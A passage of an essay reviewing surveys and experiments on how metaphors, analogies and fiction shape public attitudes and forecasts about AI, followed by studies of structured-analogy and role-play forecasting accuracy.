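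Cheng and colleagues tested whether the metaphors people used for AI were related to how much they trusted it. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how much people used AI accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors raised this to 15%, and adding the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness raised it to 21%. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, and those who compared it to a brain or a god trusted it more. Trust is only loosely a forecast, but one of the three statements used to measure it was that AI "will have a positive effect on most people".

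### Why viewing and belief may go together

Someone who thinks AI companies steal artists' work will probably distrust AI and also call it a thief, so the metaphor may not have caused the distrust. Cheng and colleagues accept that they can't draw causal conclusions, because they questioned each person only once. Surveys that link beliefs about AI to films have the same problem.

The American survey from 2020 found little sign that people who learn about AI from entertainment are more afraid of it. These people were no more likely than others to say that AI could take over the world. Nader and colleagues found that views of AI were more strongly linked to whether people thought entertainment portrays it realistically. People who thought so were less likely than those who disagreed to say that AI could replace jobs (54% against 69%) or carry out surveillance (45% against 59%), and they were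 more optimistic about AI's future.

They were also slightly more likely to say that AI could take over the world (24% to 19%). Nader and colleagues report a statistically significant relationship, but a gap that small between groups of 455 and 175 people could easily be due to chance. Their test may have reached significance because it included the many people who had no view on realism. Even the larger gaps don't show which belief causes the other, because someone who already expects to befriend an AI may find a film like *Her* realistic for that reason.

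The British survey raises a similar difficulty. For each of eight claims about what AI might do, respondents said whether they had heard it, how they felt about it and how likely they thought it was.

| AI might… | Had heard it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| replace the need for people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
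| make computers more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| strengthen military power | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| be better company than other people | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| let us live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| make us more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

The four claims that most people had heard were also the four that most people thought likely. Hearing a claim repeatedly may make it more believable. But journalists and friends may also talk more about things that really are likely, and people who already believe a claim may be quicker to notice it.

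A third factor could also explain a link between viewing and belief. Suppose that half the population is keen on technology and half isn't (the numbers are invented). Of the keen half, 80% watch science fiction and 60% expect robots to run most companies one day. Of the other half, 20% watch it and 20% expect this. Watching changes nobody's mind in this example. But 80% of viewers are keen on technology, so the share of viewers who expect robot-run companies is

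0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%

while the share among non-viewers is

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%

A survey would find that viewers were almost twice as likely to expect robot-run companies, and someone could easily blame the films.

Researchers can adjust for factors they have measured, such as age and education, but they rarely measure everything that matters. A February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults covered two technologies that don't exist, uploading minds to computers and making other planets habitable. After adjustments for age, gender, politics, religion and several other factors, people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of both. The link with expectation was weaker: on a scale from 0 to 3, the most frequent viewers rated habitable planets about a quarter of a point more likely than the least frequent viewers did, and there was no clear overall difference for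 mind uploading. Perhaps science fiction makes people want a technology more than it makes them expect it, or perhaps people who want it watch more science fiction. Randomised experiments can separate these explanations because the researchers decide who sees which story.

### The forecasts that surveys measure

The best source of checkable public forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey that collects probabilities from AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records at predicting events.

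In spring 2026 the panel predicted how AI would perform on a METR measure that estimates the length of software tasks AI can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. When the survey began in April, AI could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Median forecast | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
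|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Year AI reaches 8-hour tasks at 80% success | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |

The groups nearly agree about 2026 but differ by up to nine years about what follows. The public's first answer implies that task length will double in about eight months. Getting from three hours to eight takes roughly one and a half more doublings, or about one every seven years over the decade to 2037. The experts' answers also imply a slowdown, to about one doubling every three years. These medians come from separate questions, so it's possible that no individual held both views. But the public seems either to expect progress to slow abruptly or not to have compared the two answers.

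The public's slower forecast doesn't fit the idea that films make people expect too much too soon. It may have the same cause as the Budapest students' tendency to place dramatic changes in the distant future, but this is a guess, since the published medians don't show what people based their forecasts on.

Economic forecasts come closer to describing the kind of society AI will bring. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public (Forecasting Research Institute summary, 2026). But even a perfect forecast of growth or employment would leave open who depends on whom. If most people lost their jobs, they could rely on a few companies, a dictator, or a generous income approved by an elected parliament. LEAP's 2026 survey also asked about AI's overall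 impact on human society, but any of these outcomes could count as a very large impact.

Pollsters do not seem to have asked the public in 2025 or 2026 how likely it is that a few AI owners will hold most political power, that a ruler will use AI to make himself impossible to remove, or that competing AI systems will escape anyone's control. The nearest question may be the older British one about computers becoming "more powerful than us"; 30% of respondents thought this likely and 16% unlikely. The wording is ambiguous, because a computer could be more powerful than people at calculation without governing anyone.

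The same survey contains better evidence of how people think about power, though it concerns the present. Cave and colleagues found that 62% of respondents did not feel able to influence how AI develops, and asked them why. Some said companies would go ahead whatever individuals thought. Others pointed to scientists who never listen, or to governments, which one person considered "too weak to reel in the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence". These respondents said who they thought was in charge without using historical or fictional analogies.

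A poll on what form society will take would need to allow answers outside its listed options. An early LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 but didn't let participants choose "none of these". It also asked them to predict which description panelists would eventually pick, rather than how likely each one was. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics pointed out this difference. If a poll offered only feudal, despotic and ecosystem futures, someone who expected elected governments to stay in control couldn't say so.

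## Experiments: whether an analogy or a story changes what people expect

In a randomised experiment, researchers pick at random who reads a comparison or watches a film. People who were already keen on technology end up in each group in roughly equal numbers, so they are unlikely to explain a difference in the answers. Researchers have run such experiments on historical analogies, metaphors and stories, and several recent experiments concern AI.

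Few of the experiments asked people for a forecast of what will happen. Most asked for a policy preference (what a government should do) or an attitude (whether something is good, justified or somebody's fault). Either can change while a person's forecast stays the same. For example, an alarming article might convince someone that AI is bad for society without changing her estimate of how many jobs it will replace.

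### Munich, Vietnam and the Gulf War

In *Seeing the Past in the Present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked political science students what the United States should do about an invented crisis in which an aggressive dictatorship threatened a small democratic neighbour. One version contained trivial reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing held in Winston Churchill Hall. Another hinted at Vietnam, with refugees fleeing in small boats and a hall named after Dean Rusk, secretary of state during that war. Students who read the first version recommended more forceful intervention. Yet the groups gave much the same answers when Gilovich asked how similar the crisis was to each war, so they probably hadn't noticed that the reminders influenced them.

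The students may have recommended force because they expected the aggressor to keep going, as Hitler did after Munich, or because Churchill's name made standing firm seem honourable. Only the first explanation would mean their forecast had changed. Another part of the study came closer to measuring such a change by asking people to judge how well invented college football players would do as professionals. They rated a player's prospects higher when he had an irrelevant link to an established star.

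If analogies for AI work the same way, a pollster can't find out whether a comparison to feudalism shaped someone's forecast by asking whether AI reminds them of feudalism. The pollster would have to present the comparison to some people and not to others.

*If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?* (1992), by Barbara Spellman and Keith Holyoak, examined how people complete an analogy that somebody else has started. In January 1991, as American-led forces began bombing Iraq, they asked undergraduates to suppose that Saddam Hussein corresponded to Hitler, and then to say who or what matched President Bush, the United States and other parties to the conflict. Students who matched Bush with Franklin Roosevelt tended to match the United States of 1991 with the United States of the 1940s, while those who matched him with Churchill tended to match the country with Britain. In later experiments,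 students first read summaries of the Second World War that made either Roosevelt or Churchill a better fit for Bush, and their matches for leader and country shifted together.

The Gulf War results are good evidence for Gentner's view that people carry over connected systems of relations instead of isolated likenesses. They concern how people interpret an analogy, not what they predict from it, but they show how two people could accept the same analogy and make different forecasts. If AI companies are lords, the government might be a king whom the lords can defy, or another lord. Someone who pictures a weak king has more reason to expect that laws won't restrain the companies. The idea that people reason this way from the feudal analogy is an inference from the Gulf War results.

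### Crime as a beast or a virus

The experiment on crime that the Institute for Law & AI cites comes from Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky's *Metaphors We Think With* (2011). Across five experiments, 1,482 students read about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. In one version, the reports differed by a single word, and 71% of students who read that crime was a "beast" ravaging the city wanted tougher enforcement, compared with 54% of those who read that it was a "virus". Thibodeau and Boroditsky say such differences were larger than the gap between Republicans and Democrats. When students in the first experiment were asked what had influenced them most, only 3% mentioned the metaphor. The metaphor had no effect when it came at the end of the report, which suggests that it worked by shaping how students read the facts.

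Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers ran four follow-up experiments, published in 2014 as *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* They added a version of the report with no metaphor, removed other wording that might have supported the metaphors, and in two experiments asked people for their preferences before they read anything. The metaphor made no difference. People favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever version they read.

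Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that opinion about crime had shifted since their first experiments, so the old answer options no longer separated people in the same way. With updated options, they again found that the metaphor had an effect. Their explanation could well be right, since a metaphor can do little to persuade people who already agree. But it also means that the effect depends on which answers researchers offer and what people already thought. The original 17-point gap is therefore a poor guide to how much a word like "serf" would change anyone's forecast.

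The follow-up experiments also show why a group that reads no metaphor is useful. Suppose that 60% of people favour enforcement before reading, and that afterwards 75% of the "beast" group and 70% of the "virus" group do (the numbers are invented). Both groups became stricter, by 15 and 10 points, and the metaphor accounts for at most five of those points. Comparing the groups only with each other would wrongly suggest that the virus metaphor makes people more lenient.

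### Writing about AI as if it were human

Critics of AI coverage often complain that phrases such as "the model thinks" mislead readers about what machines can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* on Americans recruited online between January and May 2026. They excluded people who did badly on a reading test, which left 815 participants.

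Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Four groups read neutral articles, two about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and two about recommendation systems, like those that suggest films. For each topic, one group's articles described AI in human terms, and the other's gave the same content in plainer wording. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how large models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

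The effect of the wording is the difference between how far the two groups moved:

effect = (after − before, human-like wording) − (after − before, plain wording)

Participants in this study forecast whether AI would be as good as human doctors and teachers in 10 to 20 years, and whether it would replace experts and human interaction. They also rated statements about humans losing control of advanced AI. Finally, they answered questions about who was to blame when an AI system caused harm, how far testing could make AI safe, and whether AI was good or bad for society.

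Hou and colleagues measured the strength of their evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses:

BF₁₀ = P(data if there is an effect) / P(data if there is none)

BF₀₁ is the same ratio inverted. If someone starts out thinking an effect and no effect are equally likely, a BF₀₁ of 7 should raise her probability of no effect to 7/8, or about 88%. A Bayes factor can support the conclusion that there is no effect, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to detect one.

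With both topics combined, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on twelve of the thirteen outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, there was weak evidence of an effect on that question, but one weak result among so many could easily be due to chance. The study does not rule out small effects or effects that build up over years of reading such articles.

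A fifth group of 97 people read three unedited articles about the dangers of AI, one of which suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Their view of AI's effect on society became much worse (BF₁₀ = 147,324), and they became less confident that testing can make AI safe (BF₁₀ = 37). These Bayes factors measure how strong the evidence for each change is, not how large the change was.

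Their forecasts about work did not change in the same way. On the combined measure of whether AI will match, replace or be preferable to human workers, the data were seven times as probable if the articles had no effect as if they had one. That may be because articles about catastrophe give readers little reason to revise their view of doctors and teachers. The result for losing control of AI, which is much closer to the articles' subject, was inconclusive. The study therefore offers good evidence that an explicit argument can quickly change how people feel about AI, but no clear evidence that it changes what they expect AI to do.

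The evidence from this fifth group is also weaker than that from the other four. Hou and colleagues compared its members only with their own earlier answers, and some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. On safety testing and loss of control, participants answered one set of questions before reading and a different set afterward, always in the same order. If the second set was harder to agree with, scores would fall even if nobody's view had changed. This does not affect the comparison of wordings, because everyone in that comparison answered the same two sets and the difference cancels out. It also does not affect the finding about society, which rests on one repeated question.

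### Messages about bias and power

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for campaigners who want the public to see bias in AI as a social problem, draws on a larger set of experiments. The institute's *Methods Supplement* (2026) describes three surveys of 7,867 American adults in total, which ran from July 2022, before ChatGPT came out, to March 2023. Participants were randomly assigned to read one of 32 short messages or none. Those assigned a message had to keep it on screen for at least 30 seconds, and everyone then rated statements about AI.

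Two metaphors shifted participants' views of AI bias. Compared with reading nothing, reading that AI can "amplify" society's biases lowered agreement that AI is unbiased by 4.0% and raised agreement that biased AI causes harm by 3.6%, though the second effect was only marginally significant. Reading that AI "echoes" society's biases raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 1.8%, which was not statistically significant. The increase was 6.5% when the message added that AI echoes the interests of the powerful.

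Some messages without a metaphor had effects of similar size. Two descriptions of how people choose the data, design the system and interpret its results reduced agreement with the idea that AI doesn't need humans by 4.4% and 6.2%. Explaining that AI is only as good as its data also made people less likely to think it unbiased. The FrameWorks Institute also found that a message about justice helped people see how biased AI can harm communities of color and people with low incomes.

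The institute publishes effect sizes only for the messages it recommends, so these figures probably overstate how well the messages work. It tested 32 messages against at least five sets of questions, for at least 160 comparisons. Even if no message had any effect, about eight of every 160 comparisons would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level by chance, about four of them in the direction the institute hoped for.

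Two other messages made the core claim of the feudal analogy without mentioning lords. One described America as a system "rigged to benefit a few people", in which the rich use AI to keep their position and leave everyone else behind. The other blamed big corporations. These messages would have been a natural comparison for a version that did mention lords, but the published effect sizes don't include either of them.

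Most of the statements that participants rated were about what AI is like now. A few were simple forecasts about who will use power and how, such as whether the government would pass laws to reduce bias in AI and whether companies would reduce it themselves. The published effects also leave out these forecasts.

The project came closest to showing a changed forecast in interviews and focus groups, where participants read that AI finds patterns in data but isn't conscious as humans are. Some had just argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over, and the statement seemed to reassure them. The FrameWorks Institute regards this as clearing up a misconception.

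The message may have replaced one mistake with another. Whether a machine is conscious is a separate question from whether it could take power from people, just as a chess program can beat someone without experiencing anything. In Gentner's terms, consciousness is an attribute of the machine, while people who fear a takeover usually have in mind a causal relation between its capabilities, its goals and human control. If someone drops that fear only because she believes the machine isn't conscious, the message has changed her forecast without giving her a good reason, though her new forecast could still be more accurate. The institute's own guide warns that the same statement might also encourage people to think AI is objective.

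### Progress, Pandora's box and pictures of Skynet

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that used images from *The Terminator*, conducted in March 2020 with 1,936 American adults from a nationally representative panel. Some participants read a sentence saying that AI can improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Others read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", which the researchers call a Pandora's box frame. A third group read both sentences and a fourth read neither. Separately, participants saw pictures of virtual assistants, friendly robots or film villains, or no pictures at all. The villains were a Terminator robot, the logo of Skynet (the network that starts the war in those films) and Ultron from the *Avengers* series.

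Participants then rated their support for developing AI, funding AI research and banning AI. On a scale from 0 to 4, where higher means more supportive of AI, those who read about progress averaged 2.59 and those who read about danger averaged 2.41. The standardised difference was 0.17, which means a random person from the progress group would be more supportive than a random person from the danger group about 55% of the time. People who read neither sentence averaged 2.50, which was not significantly different from either group.

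The pictures had no significant effect on their own, but they had a small effect in combination with the sentences. Support was highest (2.70) among people who read about progress and saw Alexa and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among people who read about danger and saw Skynet and Ultron. Bingaman and colleagues think a matching sentence may help people work out what a picture is meant to imply.

That gap of about half a point is less impressive than it looks, because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 groups of about 120 people each. With groups that small, chance would produce a gap of about 0.3 even if no sentence or picture had any effect. However, the two extreme groups were the ones that a theory of matching messages would predict.

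A picture of the Terminator is about as strong a reminder of fictional AI as a survey can offer, so it is informative that the pictures alone didn't change people's support for AI. This is consistent with the Budapest interviews, in which most students had the films in mind but didn't believe them. However, support for AI doesn't show what people expect it to do. Someone could see the picture, raise her estimate of the chance of disaster from 5% to 10%, and still want governments to fund research, perhaps to make AI safer.

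### Dystopian stories and rebellion

Of the experiments on fiction, those in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) come closest to testing a whole social order. They used *The Hunger Games*, in which a rich capital rules over poor districts and makes their children fight to the death on television, and *Divergent*, in which a government sorts everyone into factions. Participants read a passage from one of the novels and watched scenes from its film adaptation. They then rated on a 100-point slider how justifiable various actions would be against a government that people see as unjust.

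The first experiment involved 272 adults from an online marketplace for small jobs. The average rating for armed rebellion was 13 among those who saw nothing beforehand, 22 after *The Hunger Games* and 24 after *Divergent*. For violent protest, the averages were 12, 20 and 18, respectively. Ratings for civil disobedience didn't change significantly, so the stories increased approval of violence more clearly than approval of protest in general.

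The second experiment, with 406 college-age participants, tested whether any violent film would have the same effect. One group watched violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, which have no political message. As Jones and Paris explain on the political science website Good Authority, this group was no more willing to justify violent action than people who had watched nothing. *The Hunger Games* again raised the rating for armed rebellion, this time from 22 to 31.

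A third experiment compared *The Hunger Games* with real news reports and footage of the 2013–14 protests in Thailand, in which government forces used tear gas and water cannons. Violent protest scored 30 after the story and 23 after the news. In an article for Good Authority, Jones and Paris take this to suggest that fiction can sometimes be more powerful than news. The evidence is weaker than in the first two experiments, because violent protest and armed rebellion each scored only about five points higher after the story than among people who had seen nothing, and neither difference was statistically significant.

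Jones and Paris also used one-tailed tests, which can detect a change only in the predicted direction. A result that just reaches the 5% level in such a test would reach only the 10% level in an ordinary two-tailed test. The results for armed rebellion in the first two experiments would still reach the 5% level in a two-tailed test, as would the seven-point rise they found when they combined all three experiments.

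The third experiment also asked participants to rate how effective different actions are as a response to injustice, which is closer to a forecast than approval of violence is. Violent actions averaged 41 after the story, 33 after the news and 38 with neither. Only the difference between the story and the news was significant. A story may therefore make people more willing to say that rebellion is right without making them much more confident that it works. The news footage, in which soldiers and police push protesters back, may have lowered that confidence, but the study can't confirm this.

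Jones and Paris found no evidence that dystopian stories reduce trust in politics or people's sense that they can make a difference. A despotic or feudal picture of AI might still make the public fatalistic, or it might make people angry enough to resist, which could help prevent the forecast from coming true. There is no direct evidence for either possibility, and the finding may not extend to an essay about rent from cloud platforms, which has no equivalent of the teenage heroes who fight back in *The Hunger Games*.

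People who knew *The Hunger Games* approved more of violent action than people who didn't, though this may only reflect who chooses such books. The excerpts raised approval by about eight points among people who knew the story and two points among those who didn't, but the difference between these effects was not statistically significant. A reminder of a familiar story can apparently still change people's views.

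### Killer robots and other machines

Campaigners for a treaty to ban autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and critics suspect that the phrase scares people by reminding them of films. The political scientist Charli Carpenter reports that support for a ban campaign did not depend on whether a survey used that phrase or "fully autonomous weapons". She concludes that people fear the weapons themselves, though she thinks the label attracts media coverage.

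Kevin Young and Carpenter then tested science fiction more directly in a survey experiment published in 2018. In an article for Good Authority, they describe the worry behind the study, that popular culture shapes the debate over whether to ban autonomous weapons. They asked some people about science fiction films before asking about the weapons, to bring the films to mind, and asked others about the films afterwards. In a passage that the entertainment website Bleeding Cool quotes, they explain that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and more so if the questions about films came first. The order of the questions made a difference only among the most knowledgeable fans, not in the sample as a whole.

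The link between watching science fiction and opposing the weapons could have the same causes as the links in ordinary surveys, because the study didn't randomly assign people to watch science fiction. The order of the questions was random, so the extra opposition among fans who were asked about films first is better evidence of influence. That evidence concerns a policy preference and a small group. But science fiction fans may be more common among people who write about AI's future than among the public, and if so, films could affect published forecasts more than a general survey suggests.

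Appel, Krause and colleagues argue in *Meaning Through Fiction* that science fiction gives meaning to new technologies that people would otherwise find unsettling. To test this, they showed people either a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role or a different film, and measured their responses on two occasions. They studied how people make sense of robots, which could affect whether someone wants one at home but has little bearing on who would own the robots or make the rules.

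Few of these experiments measure responses more than once, which may matter. Markus Appel and Tobias Richter reported in 2007 that claims in a fictional story persuaded readers more strongly after two weeks than immediately after reading. One possible reason is that people remember a claim longer than they remember that it came from a story. Experiments that measure opinions only immediately could therefore understate fiction's effect, or overstate it if a film puts people in a mood that passes by the next morning.

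Stories can change what people believe to be fact, as well as their attitudes. In *Learning Facts From Fiction* (2003), Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger found that people who read false statements in short stories later repeated some of them in a general knowledge test. The average effect on belief is modest, though. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Kurt Braddock and James Dillard found a correlation of 0.17 between reading or watching a story and holding the beliefs it conveys, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation in belief.

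### Words, arguments and whole stories

| Study | What differed between groups | Kind of answer | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilovich | Reminders of the Second World War or Vietnam | Policy preference | More support for intervention after reminders of the Second World War |
| Spellman and Holyoak | Summaries of the Second World War | Interpretation | People matched leaders and countries as a set |
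| Thibodeau and Boroditsky | "Beast" or "virus" | Policy preference | Gap of 17 points, but Steen and co-authors found none |
| Hou and colleagues | Human-like or plain wording | Attitudes and forecasts | Little or no effect |
| Hou and colleagues | Articles on AI's dangers (before and after) | Attitudes and forecasts | Worse view of AI, no change in forecasts about work |
| FrameWorks Institute | Short messages about bias | Mostly beliefs about AI today | Published effects of about 2% to 7% |
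| Bingaman and colleagues | A sentence on progress or danger, and pictures | Support for AI | Standardised difference of 0.17 between sentences |
| Jones and Paris | Dystopian story or none | Attitude | Armed rebellion seven points more justifiable |
| Young and Carpenter | Whether questions about films came first | Policy preference | Effect only among keen fans |

None of these experiments gave people a feudal, despotic or ecosystem account of AI and asked what form society would take, and none scored a forecast against what later happened. No published experiment seems to have done either for these three analogies. *The Hunger Games* depicts a social order, Spellman and Holyoak's students worked with a system of political roles, and Hou and colleagues asked for forecasts about AI. Any claim that the three analogies change forecasts of the society AI will bring is therefore an inference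 from studies that each included only part of what a direct test would need.

These results are poor evidence that stories have stronger effects than arguments, and arguments stronger effects than single words, even though they seem to suggest that ranking. Participants in the FrameWorks surveys might have spent half a minute on their message, while those who saw *The Hunger Games* read several pages and then watched film scenes. The studies also measured different things, and approval of rebellion may be easier to shift than support for AI. To compare formats fairly, an experiment would have to make the same claim in a word, an argument and a story, and ask everyone the same questions.

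There is better support for a narrower point, which is that the claims in a text matter more than its imagery. Two studies suggest this because they kept part of the message constant. Hou and colleagues changed how articles described AI without changing the content, and opinions barely moved. FrameWorks kept the word "echo" and added a claim about power, and the effect rose from 1.8% to 6.5%, though the institute does not report a test of whether those figures differ. If this holds for forecasts of society, telling people that a few companies will own what everyone else needs may account for most of the effect, and calling the owners "lords" may add little.

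Gilovich's experiment suggests the opposite, because his cues worked without making any claims. Perhaps they worked because Munich and Vietnam bring to mind well-known stories with clear endings, one about the danger of giving in and the other about the danger of getting involved. A verb like "think" doesn't bring a story to mind. Feudalism may be somewhere in between. Most people can picture a castle and a peasant, but fewer could say how serfdom ended, so people who read about lords might get an idea of who would be in charge but not of how long it would last.

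## Accuracy tests: whether analogies improve or worsen forecasts

An analogy can change a forecast without making it more accurate. Researchers can test accuracy only on questions whose answers become known, and nobody will know for years what society with advanced AI will look like. The tests therefore cover other subjects, such as strikes, company takeovers, film revenues and international crises. In the most relevant test, experts who thought of several analogies forecast fairly well, while those who thought of only one did little better than those who thought of none.

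Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a remedy for forecasters' suspected habit of finding one analogy that supports a forecast and then stopping the search. Their longer working paper of the same title (Green and Armstrong, 2004) gives an example. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, it relied on Milford Haven in Britain as the most comparable site and looked no further. In 1986 two researchers objected that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. The objection was sound even before the spill, because a short record at one site is weak evidence of how often accidents occur. The spill itself doesn't prove that Eastport would have been dangerous.

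### Structured analogies, step by step

Green and Armstrong's procedure, *structured analogies*, divides the work between experts and an administrator:

1. The administrator writes a short, accurate description of the target, with a list of possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations, ideally at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without yet considering how similar they are to the target.
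4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates each analogy's similarity from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one of the target's possible outcomes.
5. The administrator derives a forecast from these answers by a rule chosen in advance. In this study, the rule was to take the outcome of the analogy that the expert rated most similar.

Experts do not make the forecast themselves in the last step, because Green and Armstrong assumed that experts have useful knowledge but combine it unreliably.

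One of their eight test cases was a takeover battle between two American telephone companies in 2001, which they disguised as "Expander" and "Localville". Localville had offered to sell Expander its mobile business. Expander refused, and instead bid $43 a share for the whole company, over 40% more than the market price. Localville's board rejected the bid. Experts had to say whether the bid would fail completely, whether Expander would buy only the mobile business, or whether it would buy the whole company, either for about $43 a share or for much more. A completed questionnaire in the working paper lists three analogies:

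| Analogy | Comparison with the target | Similarity | Closest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank takeover | Same issue, different industry | 8 | Whole company, about $43 |
| Merger of government agencies | Also a takeover, but the government ordered it | 4 | Whole company, much more than $43 |
| Merger of two facilities | Also combined similar operations | 3 | Mobile business only |

The bank takeover has the highest rating, so the rule forecasts that Expander will buy the whole company for about $43 a share. The expert made the same prediction, and both were wrong. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) identifies the real companies as Alltel and CenturyTel. In 2002, Alltel bought only the mobile business, for $1.65 billion. The analogy that the expert had considered least similar pointed to the correct outcome.

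This was the hardest of the eight cases. Only one of the 12 forecasts made with structured analogies was right, and none of the eight that experts made using unaided judgement were. A random guess had a 25% chance of being right.

### How much the method helped

Averaged over the eight conflicts, unaided experts chose the right outcome 32% of the time, barely better than the 28% expected from guessing. Forecasts based on structured analogies were right 46% of the time and did better in seven of the eight conflicts. The difference was statistically significant in a one-tailed test (P = 0.04), but probably would not have been in a two-tailed test.

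The experts in the two groups may also have differed. At first Green and Armstrong sent out equal numbers of each version of the task, but few people completed the longer ones, so they later asked mainly for structured analogies. They considered random assignment unnecessary because they wanted expertise rather than a representative sample. But on average only about 1.3% of the people on each mailing list took part, and people willing to complete a longer questionnaire may have been keener or better informed.

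Another choice probably matters less. Green and Armstrong counted 44 forecasts as unaided judgement because the experts who made them were asked for analogies and couldn't think of any. Counting those as analogy forecasts instead would lower the analogy method's average from 46% to about 42%, going by the counts in the working paper, so most of its advantage remains.

A later study also found that structured analogies improved forecasts, but it suggests a smaller benefit. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting special events* (2015), Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues asked people to forecast the impact of unusual events such as conflicts and epidemics. Structured analogies improved average accuracy by 8.4% over unaided judgement, although another version of the abstract gives 5.1%. Green and Armstrong's result amounts to 21% fewer errors, but the two studies may not have measured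 improvement in the same way.

### One analogy or several

Among the experts whom Green and Armstrong asked for analogies, those who thought of none were right 34% of the time, those who thought of one 38%, and those who thought of two or more 56%. Experts with one analogy forecast better than those with none in three conflicts, worse in three and equally well in two. This suggests that relying on a single analogy neither helps nor harms forecasts much, but the evidence is thin because in four of the eight conflicts one of these two groups made fewer than five forecasts.

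Forecasts were right 60% of the time, the highest figure in the study, when the expert thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. In all other cases, they were right 39% of the time. But experts weren't assigned to these groups, so the method may not explain the gap. Suppose well-informed experts are right 60% of the time whatever method they use, other experts are right 39% of the time, and only the well-informed ones can think of two analogies. The study would then have produced the same figures even if listing analogies had no effect on accuracy.

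The experts' seniority doesn't explain the gap. Structured-analogies forecasts were slightly less accurate when they came from people with five or more years in conflict management. Innovations Report's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes a companion study by Green and Armstrong that found the same pattern in unaided judgement. Experts with less than five years' experience were right 36% of the time and more experienced ones 29%. High-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time and low-confidence ones 41%. Experts who can think of two analogies might still know more about the particular kind of dispute, or take more care.

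The 60% figure also comes from only 23 forecasts, or about three for each conflict. In a conflict with three forecasts, one different answer would move the overall average by about four percentage points. Green and Armstrong compared experts in several ways, including by experience, number of analogies, source of the analogies and collaboration, so the best-performing subgroup was likely to look more accurate than it was.

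Comparing experts with themselves provides some better evidence that the rule itself helps. After listing their analogies, experts also made their own predictions, which in 22 cases contradicted the outcomes of those analogies. The experts were right in 25% of those cases, while the rule, applied to the same analogies, was right in 45%. The sample is small, but differences between people can't explain this result.

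### Acting out the conflict

Some of the most accurate forecasts of these eight conflicts came from *simulated interaction*, which uses no historical analogies. People play the parties to a conflict and negotiate with one another, and their decision becomes the forecast. For the telephone takeover, students played the chairman and chief executive of each company.

Green first tried this in 2002 on five conflicts. Students who role-played were right 61% of the time, compared with 27% for students who used unaided judgement and 28% for experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. Critics suggested that the conflicts might not suit game theory, so in 2005 Green added three conflicts of the kinds that game theorists had written about. The table combines the results for all eight conflicts with those for structured analogies.

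| Conflict | Random guess | Unaided experts | Structured analogies | Game theorists | Role-playing students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 0% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Artists' occupation of a museum | 17% | 10% | 27% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players' pay | 25% | 18% | 57% | 29% | 60% |
| Employee's grievance over pay | 25% | 31% | 36% | 43% | 60% |
| Investment in new factories | 33% | 36% | 38% | 22% | 59% |
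| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33% | 38% | 50% | 23% | 75% |
| Syria and Iraq's dispute over water | 33% | 50% | 92% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 73% | 57% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 32% | 46% | 31% | 62% |

Other students, who read about the conflicts without acting them out, averaged 31%, so the role-players' success didn't come from being students. The most common simulation result was right for seven of the eight conflicts. Before hearing the results, 77 people with an interest in conflicts typically expected game theorists to be right half the time and role-players 40%.

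Game theory may deserve a better test, because Green found no sign that the experts had built formal models. But the comparison suggests that following how the parties respond to one another can be more informative than finding a similar-looking past case. A forecaster could apply this to AI by having people play the head of an AI company, a regulator, a general and a union leader. The organiser would still have to choose the roles and what each one wants, and if those came from a feudal template, the players would probably reproduce it. These are inferences, since Green tested the method on particular disputes between known parties.

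### From one case to a reference class

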